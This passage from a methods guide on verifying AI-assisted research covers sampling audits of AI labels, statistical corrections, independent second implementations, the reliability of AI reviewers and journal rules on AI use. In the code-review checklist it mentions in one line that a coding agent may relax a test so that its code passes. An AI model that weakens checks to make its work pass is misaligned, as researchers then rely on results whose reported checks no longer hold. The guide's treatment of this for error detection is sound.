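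| Result of the sample | Error rate, with 95% confidence | Wrong entries among 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in 100 | Below about 3% | Up to about 1,500 |
| No errors in 299 | Below 1% | Up to 500 |
| No errors in 2,995 | Below 0.1% | Up to 50 |
| 3 errors in 300 | About 0.2% to 2.9% | About 100 to 1,450 |

Even if a sample of 100 entries contains no errors, the full dataset could still contain 1,500 wrong entries. Three errors in a sample of 300 suggest an error rate of 1%, but the real rate could be almost three times as high. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take two readers about 100 hours.

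The size of the dataset hardly affects these figures. An error-free sample of 299 records supports the same claim about a dataset of 50,000 records as about one of five million. Only small batches need somewhat smaller samples. For a batch of 1,000, about 260 error-free records are enough to show an error rate below 1%.

### Rare and influential records

An overall sample gives little information about the error rate in a rare class. If 1% of the readings come from mountain stations, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them. Even if all three are correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for mountain stations is 63%. A separate sample of 100 mountain readings with no errors would lower the bound to about 3%.

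When the team combines the two samples, it has to weight each class by its share of the dataset. Suppose mountain readings make up 1% of the dataset, and the team finds 20 errors in 100 of them and 3 in 300 other readings. The correct estimate of the overall error rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.2%. Pooling the samples without weights would give 23 errors in 400, or 5.75%.

If the model assigned the class, checking only the records it put there can reveal those it wrongly included but not those it missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 bird photographs, the model labelled 30 birds as rare, all correctly, and missed 20 others. Checking those 30 would reveal no errors. The missed birds are among the 970 photographs labelled as common, and a sample of 100 of these would contain about two. Finding enough missed birds to estimate the error rate requires a large sample of the "common"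 photographs, or a sample targeted at those where the model was least certain, with weights that account for the targeting.

Some records affect the results more than others. A single wrong reading can create a false national heat record, and a few large contracts can make up most of a spending total. A random sample of 300 records from 50,000 has only a 0.6% chance of including any particular record, so people should check every record that could change a headline figure, including the highest and lowest values.

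### Accepting, repairing or rejecting the batch

The team needs to choose its rule for accepting a batch before it sees the sample. Some agencies and archives set a limit on the error rate. Otherwise, the team has to set one based on how much an error would harm users. With a limit of 1%, the simplest rule is to accept the batch if a sample of 299 records contains no errors. A batch with a true error rate of 1% then has only a 5% chance of being accepted. But this rule also rejects many good batches, as the table shows. Every rule in the table gives the same protection against accepting a batch with a 1% error rate.

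| Errors allowed | Records to check | Chance of accepting a batch with 0.5% wrong | Chance of accepting a batch with 0.2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 93% |

If the team expects the model to do very well but not perfectly, the larger sample may save time, because rejecting a good batch leads to far more work than reading another 474 entries.

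A team has to change the data in a failed batch before sampling it again, because repeated sampling gives the same batch more chances to pass. With three attempts, a batch at the 1% limit has about a 14% chance of passing at least once. Suppose 12 of 300 readings are wrong, and ten of them come from one station whose observer wrote his ones like sevens. The team can have people transcribe that station's readings by hand, then draw a fresh sample from the whole batch. It can't reuse the first sample, because it used that sample to decide what to repair. If the 12 errors have nothing in common, the team can't isolate a part to repair and has to redo the batch with another method or have people read all of it.

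A batch should also come from a single process. If the provider replaces the model or the team rewrites the instructions halfway through the logbooks, the readings before and after the change need separate samples.

### Why accurate labels can give wrong totals

As the bird photographs showed, data can pass an audit on overall accuracy and still give the wrong totals. The logbooks also contain 50,000 daily remarks, and the team wants to know how many describe a thunderstorm. The true share is 5%. The model recognises 90% of the thunderstorm remarks (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95% of the others (its specificity).

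The model correctly labels 2,250 of the 2,500 storm remarks and wrongly labels 5% of the 47,500 others, or 2,375, as storms. Its labels are 94.75% accurate, yet it labels 4,625 remarks as storms, or 9.25% of the total, when the true share is 5%. Ordinary remarks are so much more common than storm remarks that even a small error rate on them produces more false storms than real ones. A program that labelled every remark "no storm" would be slightly more accurate, at 95%.

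*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The measured share consists of the real cases that the model finds and the false ones that it adds:

measured = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

measured = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true + (1 − specificity)

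and therefore

true = (measured + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the storms, this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 ÷ 0.85 = 0.05, the correct 5%.

The correction works this well only if sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. If the team believed the specificity was 94% instead of 95%, the formula would give 3.9%. This error grows when the model's labels distinguish less well between the classes, because the formula then divides by a smaller number. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore pairs the corrected share with a confidence interval and provides a Python program that calculates both.

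Comparisons between groups also need separate estimates of the model's error rates for each group, because applying one group's rates to another can create a false difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines this risk for comparisons between AI models, but it also applies to weather stations. Suppose two regions both have storms on 5% of days, but the model's specificity is 95% in one and 92% in the other, where observers used older vocabulary. The measured share in the second region is 12.1%. Correcting both regions with a specificity of 95% gives 5% for the first and 8.4% for the second, even though storms are equally common in both.

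The formula can also fail completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI quality check on conversations with automated transaction agents. In one batch, the check flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the measured share is zero, the corrected share is zero or negative, whatever the sensitivity, and no other formula could recover the missed defects from those labels.

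### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference estimates an average or a relationship from a large set of AI values and a small gold sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its name, though they note that its simplest form is an old technique from survey statistics. For an average, the formula is

estimate = average AI value over the unsampled records − average of (AI value − human value) in the gold sample

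The second term measures how far the AI is off on average, and subtracting it removes the bias. In the storm example, the model's labels give 9.25%. Suppose the model finds 28 storms in a gold sample of 300 remarks and people find 15. The model's excess is 13 ÷ 300, or 4.33%, so the estimate is 9.25% − 4.33%, about 4.9%. The team doesn't have to calculate sensitivity or specificity.

The approximate 95% confidence interval is

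estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (AI − human) ÷ n + variance of AI values ÷ N)

where n is the size of the gold sample and N the number of other records. The method gives the most when the AI's errors vary much less than the quantity itself. If temperatures have a standard deviation of 8 °C and the model's errors one of 1 °C, 300 human readings alone give the mean temperature to within about 0.9 °C. Adding the model's readings of the other records narrows this to about 0.13 °C.

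Storms are a harder case because the model's errors vary slightly more than the storms themselves. A later version of the method, *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the AI values by a weight calculated from the data, so that weak labels count for less. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased, even if the AI is biased. The table compares the approaches for the storm remarks, with a gold sample of 300.

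| Method | Expected result | Approximate margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | 9.25% | Very small, around the wrong value |
| Gold sample alone | 5% | ±2.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity from the gold sample | 5% | ±3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 5% | ±2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight (about 0.48) | 5% | ±1.9 points |

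Two of the three corrections are slightly worse than ignoring the AI and counting storms in the gold sample. With the best weight, the AI labels add about as much precision as another 200 human ones. (The formula with sensitivity and specificity is more useful when a team already has a large collection of similar remarks with known labels.)

The best weight for the AI's labels also has to be estimated, and estimating it from a small sample adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, when estimating an average, PPI++ improves on human labels alone only if the AI's labels correlate strongly enough with the human ones. The required correlation depends on the size of the gold sample. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers an R package, pppower, that calculates how many human labels a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

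Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how accurate the AI is, but the basic version makes assumptions about the gold sample. The sample has to come from the same population as the other records, so a team can't label 300 recent remarks and use them to correct a century of logbooks. The human labels have to be right. The AI also has to be independent of the gold sample, which it isn't if the team trained the model on those records or kept rewriting the prompt until its output matched the human labels. Zrnic and Candès (2023) developed a variant in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* for teams that need a small set of labels for both training and correction. It makes better use of the labels than setting some aside for each purpose.

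None of these methods corrects individual records. The storm total may be right while thousands of remarks in the published file still have the wrong label, and those errors will affect anyone who uses the file to study a single station. A team that publishes AI labels should also publish the gold sample, with the human and AI labels for each record, and explain how it drew the sample, so that users can correct their own analyses. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for this, including the R package dsl for regressions.

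### How often AI labels change a study's conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested what happens when researchers use AI labels without such corrections. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science that had human labels, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labelled the texts using several versions of the instructions, producing 13 million labels. Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with the human labels and once with the AI labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

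A conclusion counted as wrong if only the AI labels or only the human labels showed a significant difference, or if both showed one but in opposite directions. The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels.

| Labels from | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Wrong conclusions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the best model | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
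| Llama-3.2-1B, the worst | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

High accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not eliminate it. On one task, some labels with an accuracy score of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The risk was greatest for results near the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05, where it approached 70%. Agreement between human labellers did not predict the risk, so a task that people find easy may still be unsafe to give to an AI.

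The choice of model and prompt also gives researchers a way to get the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the share was still about 70%. A team should therefore choose the model and prompt before testing its hypothesis, and report every combination it tried.

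The 31% is not the chance that a typical published finding is wrong. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which people disagreed, then treated the remaining human labels as correct. A change from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 could also count as a wrong conclusion, even if the estimated effect barely moved. Just over half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword or similar criteria rather than by information in the original datasets. The strongest model tested, GPT-4o, is well behind those of 2026.

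Newer work suggests that better models won't remove the problem, because the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of whether a drug causes an adverse event, with a true effect of 1.0. A labeller that was 85% accurate and made random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers that were about 94% accurate, but missed more events in one patient group than in the other, gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

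Yang and Wang then had eight models score the essays from a trial of a literacy programme in 30 American schools. The original human scores gave an effect of 0.44. Scores from all eight models also showed a significant benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44. In a second study, on how Russian state television reported economic news, some models reproduced the original finding that officials get credit for good news, while others suggested the opposite pattern, with officials getting blamed for bad news. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that unclear concepts, changes in context and prestige cues can each systematically shift a model's labels.

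It is less clear whether AI labels are worth adding to human ones. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, the rate of false differences was about 10% with 100 human labels alone, but 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and AI labels without a correction. Statistical corrections also reduced false differences, but they raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used AI, though about 20% were still wrong.

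Wang and Li (2026) got a more favourable result in *Beyond Hard Labels* with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. They asked each model for the probability of every category instead of a single label, then used a random sample of human labels to learn how to correct the probabilities. They tested the method on datasets about opinion in news, hate speech and protests. In all nine comparisons, its estimates were closer to the full human result than estimates from the same number of human labels alone. With 450 human labels on the protest dataset, the typical error was between 4.1 and 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for human labels alone.

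These results don't directly contradict each other, because Wang and Li measured how far the estimates were from the right value, while Baumann and colleagues counted changes in statistical significance. An estimate can improve without crossing the significance threshold. The form of the correction also mattered. On hate speech, the simpler prediction-powered correction did worse than human labels alone for two of the three models. For protests, the uncorrected AI labels came closer to the right value than the corrected ones, but a team would have to collect the human labels first to learn this.

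## Second implementations and reviewers, human and AI

A team can test its code and audit its data and still publish a wrong result, because both checks depend on what the team thought to look for. A second person or program may notice problems the team didn't look for, but this helps less if the second check could go wrong in the same way as the first.

An independent implementation is a second program that somebody writes from the same specification without seeing the first. Comparing the two can expose coding mistakes such as a reversed sign or a missing weight. It can't expose an error in the specification or the input data, because both programs use them. For example, if the specification defines the unemployment rate as a share of the total population instead of the labour force, two programs that follow it correctly will produce the same wrong rate.

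### Double programming in clinical trials

Companies that run clinical trials have long used this method, which they call double programming. A written specification defines every variable in the trial's analysis. The lead programmer writes the program that produces the official results, and a checking programmer writes another from the same specification without looking at the lead's code. Software then compares the two outputs cell by cell, and the programmers trace each difference to its cause.

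Suppose the specification defines baseline blood pressure as the last reading before the first dose. One patient had a reading of 150 at 8 a.m., took the first dose at noon and had a reading of 138 at 2 p.m. Twelve weeks later, the reading was 135. The lead program compares only dates, so it uses 138 as the baseline and reports a fall of 3. The checking program also compares times, so it uses 150 and reports a fall of 15. The checking program's result is correct under the specification, because the 138 reading came after the dose.

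Neither program counts as correct by default. If the specification had said only "the reading from the first day", both answers would have been defensible. The trial's statistician would then have had to choose one and amend the specification, and both programmers would have followed the new wording. A programmer working alone might have made that choice without noticing.

The method fails if the checking programmer copies from the lead program or adjusts the code until the numbers match. Logging every difference, with its cause and the program at fault, makes this harder to hide. The team can also use the log to see where its programs tend to go wrong.

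Writing every program twice takes a lot of work, so companies often reserve double programming for the most important results and check routine tables more lightly. Coding agents greatly reduce that work, but comparing the two programs is useful only if the second does not repeat the first's errors.

### How shared errors weaken the comparison

The chance that programs A and B are both wrong is

P(both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong, given that A is wrong)

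Suppose programs A and B are each wrong in 10% of analyses. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of analyses. If B is wrong in 60% of the cases where A is wrong, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs right | 81% | 86% |
| Only one program right | 18% | 8% |
| Both programs wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

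Programs with shared errors agree in 92% of analyses instead of 82%, so the weaker check looks more reassuring. The last row assumes the worst case, in which two wrong programs always give the same wrong answer. If they give different wrong answers, the comparison still reveals a problem.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programmers' errors are independent in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence task. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. Each program was very reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed, far more than independent errors would have produced.

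Programmers can make different mistakes and still fail on the same input, because some inputs are hard for everyone. In scientific data, the hard inputs are often edges, gaps and unusual units. Two programs may therefore agree on thousands of ordinary records and both be wrong at the boundary of a survey.

### Language models make many of the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On HELM, a public collection of test results, two related Llama models did so on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.87%. These are extreme pairs, but models with shared characteristics generally had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models. The two best models may therefore be less independent than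 one would expect.

Multiple-choice questions make such figures look worse, because they offer few ways to be wrong. With four options, two models that each pick a wrong answer at random will match a third of the time. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) used questions with ten options, which makes chance agreement less likely. On 160 of the more than 12,000 questions, all 37 models were wrong. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most common one. The actual share ranged from 23% to 100%, and on seven questions at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. The paper attributes this near-unanimity to flaws in the test, so when many models reject a reference answer, the reference needs checking.

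*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that a research group could apply to its own work. Among pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, it is the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. Comparing the two models' outputs would miss exactly these cases. For example, if there are 40 known-answer tests that at least one of the two models fails, and both give the same wrong answer on 24 of them, the comparison would miss 60% of the faulty cases.

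These studies used exam-style questions rather than programs that analyse data. They are good evidence that using a different model doesn't guarantee an independent check, but they don't measure how often models share errors in scientific code.

### Mixing people, models and methods

A second implementation or review should differ from the first in whatever is most likely to have gone wrong. Using a different model helps with coding errors but not with a bad specification.

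| Possible error | A second look that could expose it | A second look likely to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A slip in the code | Another person or model, working only from the specification | The same model, reviewing its own code in the same session |
| An ambiguous instruction | A person who lists every assumption before coding starts | Another model with the same instruction |
| An unsuitable method | A program that uses a different method | A program that follows the same method |
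| Faulty cleaning | A program that starts from the raw files | A program that starts from the cleaned table |
| The wrong question | A specialist in the subject | Any program that answers the same question |

For an important published result, a group could have one company's model write the main program and another company's model write a second one, starting from the raw data. A person who has seen neither program could then work out a few cases by hand. This goes further than level 5 of the PROOF Ladder, where a different agent regenerates the analysis but may share the original agent's blind spots.

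The second program doesn't have to be complete. If the main program uses a complicated statistical model to estimate a warming trend, a 20-line script that fits a straight line to the annual means is a useful comparison. The two trends are not expected to match exactly, but if one is 0.2 °C per decade and the other is 2.0 °C, somebody has to explain the difference. A simple script also gives a person less code to read.

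### Human teams with and without AI

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta et al., 2026, *PNAS*) reports a randomized experiment comparing how well people check research with and without AI. The 288 researchers worked in 103 teams at seven events between February and November 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a social science paper, find coding errors and propose further checks.

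The human-only teams could not use AI, while the AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. The AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, the code or the data themselves. The main models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
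| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error was one that could in principle affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in defining a main variable. After statistical adjustment, AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error than human-only teams (confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). The differences in the number of minor errors found could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that teams with AI reported more false errors.

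The advantage of working without AI was uneven. Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than every other group. Stata teams worked on different papers from teams that used R, another statistics program, so the result may depend partly on which papers they received. The experiment used only 12 papers, and the organisers did not choose them at random.

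The models are now old, and a current agent can run code and inspect files with far less help. The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a current agent would achieve, and Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound. But better models may not close the gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams if the gap arose because people with an assistant read the code less closely. The experiment cannot show whether that was the reason.

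The experiment also shows that a successful reproduction is weak evidence that the code is correct. To reproduce a result, a team had to run the original code on the original data and get the published numbers. The organisers had deliberately chosen papers with known coding errors, and nearly all human-only teams still reproduced the selected results.

Teams of several people missed, on average, 85% of the errors that the organisers already knew about. The adjusted differences between the groups imply that human-only teams missed nearly 80%.

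Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors they both missed, even without a list of known errors. Suppose Maria finds 12 errors and Tom finds 10, with 6 on both lists. Tom found half of Maria's errors, so he probably finds about half of all errors, which suggests a total of 20. Together they found 16, leaving about 4. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. If Maria and Tom both tend to find the easy errors, the real number left will be higher than this estimate.

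### What AI reviewers have found

AI can search far more material than people have time to read. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, used an AI model to predict the boiling points of molecules. Its predictions kept disagreeing with a widely used reference database that dates back more than 75 years. Pios first assumed the model was wrong, but when he read the original literature, he found that the errors were in the database. Some inaccurate measurements had passed from century-old studies into modern reference works.

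AI has also found many errors in conference papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, and ignores matters of judgment such as novelty. Its developers ran it on 2,500 machine-learning papers. Human experts checked 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 83.2%. According to Qazinform, the average number of errors per paper at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. If the experts' confirmation rate applies to these papers, about one of the 5.9 errors would be a false alarm.

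Many authors find such checks useful before they submit a paper. Qazinform reports on a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to another AI conference, ICML 2026. Of these, 35% said that Google's Paper Assistant Tool had identified errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said that its feedback had led them to run more experiments. These results are self-reported, but the authors were in a good position to judge whether an error was real.

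In mathematics, a reader can sometimes confirm an error in minutes. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in a proof from his own 2023 paper, and a co-author had already noticed it. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

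In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, discusses a larger search in which AI looked for counterexamples to claims in papers that mathematicians had posted online. It found major errors in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026, but in only two of 137 papers (1.46%) from August and September. The second figure is very uncertain because the count is so small. Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain part of the fall. If so, the fall may overstate the improvement, because authors will have removed only the errors that AI can find.

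Models also do well at finding errors that researchers plant. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a preprint that gave 15 language models three clinical-trial manuscripts from a 2008 experiment. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the planted errors, while the experiment's 607 human reviewers had found 27%. The 96% is a strong result, but the comparison is unfair to the reviewers, because nobody had asked them to list every error and some may have stopped once they had enough reason to reject the paper.

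### When the claimed errors are false

In November 2026 a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped identify 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026), a computer scientist who works with astronomers, examined the claim in *In defense of astrophysics*. He found that many of the supposed errors were the AI's own mistakes, which experts could recognise quickly.

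The post said the project had audited 50,000 papers. For most, a shallow screening looked only for problems such as copied text, retractions and signs of chatbot writing, and it found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer check of 659 papers, an average of about 1.3 per paper.

Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, examined a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper on how the chemical composition of galaxies changes over time. According to the AI, the simulations matched observations only because the paper mixed different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought the paper's description of the match was perhaps generous, but supported by the evidence. He also found that the AI's proposed correction was barely readable and relied too heavily on one calibration, which specialists avoid because individual calibrations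 are uncertain. Torrey had co-written one of the papers cited against the 2015 claim, so he had little reason to defend that claim.

Checking a random sample of the 872 claims could show roughly how many are false, which can't be estimated from the few that one expert happened to know about. If specialists examined 100 randomly chosen claims and confirmed 70, the full list would probably contain between 520 and 690 real errors. The project could have checked such a sample before publishing the headline number.

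An AI reviewer can also present a disputed choice as an error. In *The Coming Replication Revolution*, Pielke describes an anonymous AI-assisted audit of 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists known for their estimates of inequality. The auditors listed 147 serious problems, but classified 94 of them as "contested choices" and concluded that none was severe enough to overturn a paper's main result outright. They published their findings without the code or data, six days before a California vote on a wealth tax, and Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job". Pielke still expects AI to make research much easier to check, and was preparing a replication of his own.

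Earlier AI reviewers were much less reliable. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its reports were correct. Scores against a fixed list can be too low because a model may report a real error that isn't on the list. But the models also rarely found the same errors again when the researchers repeated the test eight times. A single AI review that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound.

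AI reviewers can also disagree with experts about AI-written work. Inc. Russia reports a Carnegie Mellon University test in which GPT-6 Astra judged 135 papers that nine AI systems had written on open scientific problems. Scientists agreed with its judgments of scientific quality in about two-thirds of cases. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine systems, and it came first. It may have deserved first place, but using a different model as the judge would have avoided doubt about whether it favored its own papers.

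### Turning a flag into a finding

Somebody has to verify any possible error that an AI reviewer reports. A disagreement between a model and a reference does not show which one is wrong. Pios initially blamed the model, and Durrett's post shows people making the opposite mistake of accepting the AI's claims too readily.

Examples from physics also show why reference solutions need checking along with AI answers. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts review answers that benchmarks had marked wrong. Most had been marked wrong because of incorrect reference solutions, unclear questions or faulty grading. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* describes a set of 50 difficult problems with solutions by physicists. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have solved nearly 90% of them. It then identified subtle errors in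 some of the official solutions, and after the physicists corrected these, it had solved 49 of the 50.

The cost of finding each real error depends on how many flags are false:

time per real error = time to check one flag ÷ share of flags that are real

If each flag takes an hour to check and 83.2% of a tool's flags are correct, finding one real error takes an average of 72 minutes. If only 6.1% are correct, it takes more than 16 hours. Checking all 872 astrophysics claims at an hour each would take one person about five months. The people who know enough to check them often wrote the disputed papers or work closely with someone who did, and they have other work to do.

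False alarms can also damage the record if a researcher trusts them and replaces a correct value with a wrong one. A public accusation can hurt an author's reputation even if it later proves unfounded.

A good flag from a reviewer is easy to check. Castillo-Ramirez says he can verify a specific counterexample in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. For code, the researcher can ask the AI reviewer to name the line at fault and supply a small input, the output the program should return, and why. The researcher then runs the program on that input. If the outputs match, the flag is probably false. If they don't, the researcher works out the correct output by hand, because the reviewer may have got it wrong.

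### What to read first when time is short

Human code review means that somebody other than the author reads the code before others rely on it. Malinowski (2026), in *ai reviewer*, describes how peer reviewers of papers usually cope with limited time. They skim, check a few points and look closely only at claims that seem suspicious. Reviewers of code face the same temptation as the amount of AI-written code grows, but silent errors rarely look suspicious. It is therefore better to start with the parts most likely to change the result:

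1. **The specification.** The reviewer checks that it names the right quantity, unit and group of records, because every later check depends on it.
2. **Lines that drop, merge, fill or convert records.** A search for the relevant commands finds most of them quickly, even in a long program.
3. **Numbers written into the code.** Each needs a source. Asking where a number came from was how Nguyen exposed the correction factor of 0.27.
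4. **Places where the program continues after a failure.** The reviewer looks for default values and for error messages that nobody would see.
5. **Changes to tests and tolerances.** An agent may have relaxed a test to make its code pass.
6. **A few complete records.** The reviewer follows each one from the raw file to the final output, including one at an edge and one with a missing value.

Human review of code for plots, page layout and file names can usually wait, unless a plot is itself the result. An AI reviewer can read this code in the meantime.

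A reviewer with only ten minutes should read the specification and follow one difficult record by hand. For the temperature program, this could be a month of Fahrenheit readings from one station, with a -999 in the middle. That record passes through the missing-value filter, the unit conversion and the monthly mean, so a mistake in any of them may show up in a single number that the reviewer can check with a calculator.

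## Acceptance and correction by journals, archives and statistical agencies

After a team finishes its own checks, a journal editor, an archive curator or a senior statistician decides whether the work enters the record. They usually have less time than the team and see less of the work. Most of their rules on AI cover who is responsible and what authors must declare, and few require anyone to look for errors.

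### What journals ask of authors

The major publishers have similar rules, and *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) summarises them. An AI system can't be an author, and the human authors are responsible for everything in the paper. Most journals ask authors to declare their use of AI in the acknowledgements, and Springer Nature and *Science* also ban AI-generated images and figures. If authors hide their use of AI, *Science* notifies their institution, which has to investigate. *Science* can also retract the paper and bar them from publishing in the journal.

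Journals rely mostly on authors to certify that they have followed these rules. Outsiders catch some who have not, usually because a phrase such as "regenerate response" was left in the text. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, has collected 1,054 suspected cases of undeclared AI use. These are probably a small part of the total, since an analysis of more than a million papers and preprints found signs of language models in up to 22% of computer science papers.

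Editors can't reliably tell by reading whether a chatbot wrote a text. In a 2023 study that Rock-Torcivia describes, researchers missed about a third of the abstracts that ChatGPT had written and wrongly attributed 14% of the human-written ones to AI. If a chatbot wrote 100 of 1,000 abstracts, readers with those error rates would identify about 67 of them and wrongly flag 126 of the 900 human-written ones.

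Even an honest declaration of AI use doesn't show that the work is right. "We used Claude to assist with coding" gives a reviewer nothing to check. A more useful declaration would read, "Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the cleaning script, which we tested on 20 monthly means worked out by hand. Two people compared 300 transcribed readings with the scans and found three errors."

A few journals go further and run the submitted code. At the American Economic Association's journals, the data editor's team tries to reproduce a paper's results before publication. At the *Journal of Open Source Software*, reviewers install the program and work through a public checklist that covers documentation and tests. These checks catch missing files and numbers that don't match the paper. They are much worse at catching silent errors, as the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues showed.

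### Invented references in biomedical papers

A program can check in minutes whether the papers in a reference list exist, so invented references should be among the easiest AI errors for a journal to stop. To measure how many are published anyway, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, covering January 2023 to February 2026.

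CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a research team used software to detect invented references. The software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record it found with the details in the paper. If the two did not match and filters did not explain the difference, the software searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the cited title. The team counted the reference as an ordinary mistake if the work existed under another identifier, and as invented if the work was in none of the four.

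Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 were invented. They appeared in 2,810 papers, including 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews. Most of these papers had only one or two, but in a 2025 paper on surgical techniques, 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist. Those 18 named real urologists and fitted the topic closely, so a referee would have had little reason to doubt them.

The share of PubMed-indexed papers with fabricated references grew about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 was affected in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. News reports of a twelvefold rise appear to count fabricated references per 10,000 papers instead of affected papers.

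These figures could be too high or too low. The software's precision was 91%, so if that rate applies to the final list, about 360 of the 4,046 references are real. But according to Practical Neurology, the team did not estimate how many invented references the software missed, and left out references without a PubMed identifier. Topaz considers the totals conservative. The audit also can't establish who or what invented a reference. The sharp rise from mid-2024 fits the spread of language models, allowing for the months between submission and publication, but companies that sell fake papers may account for part of it.

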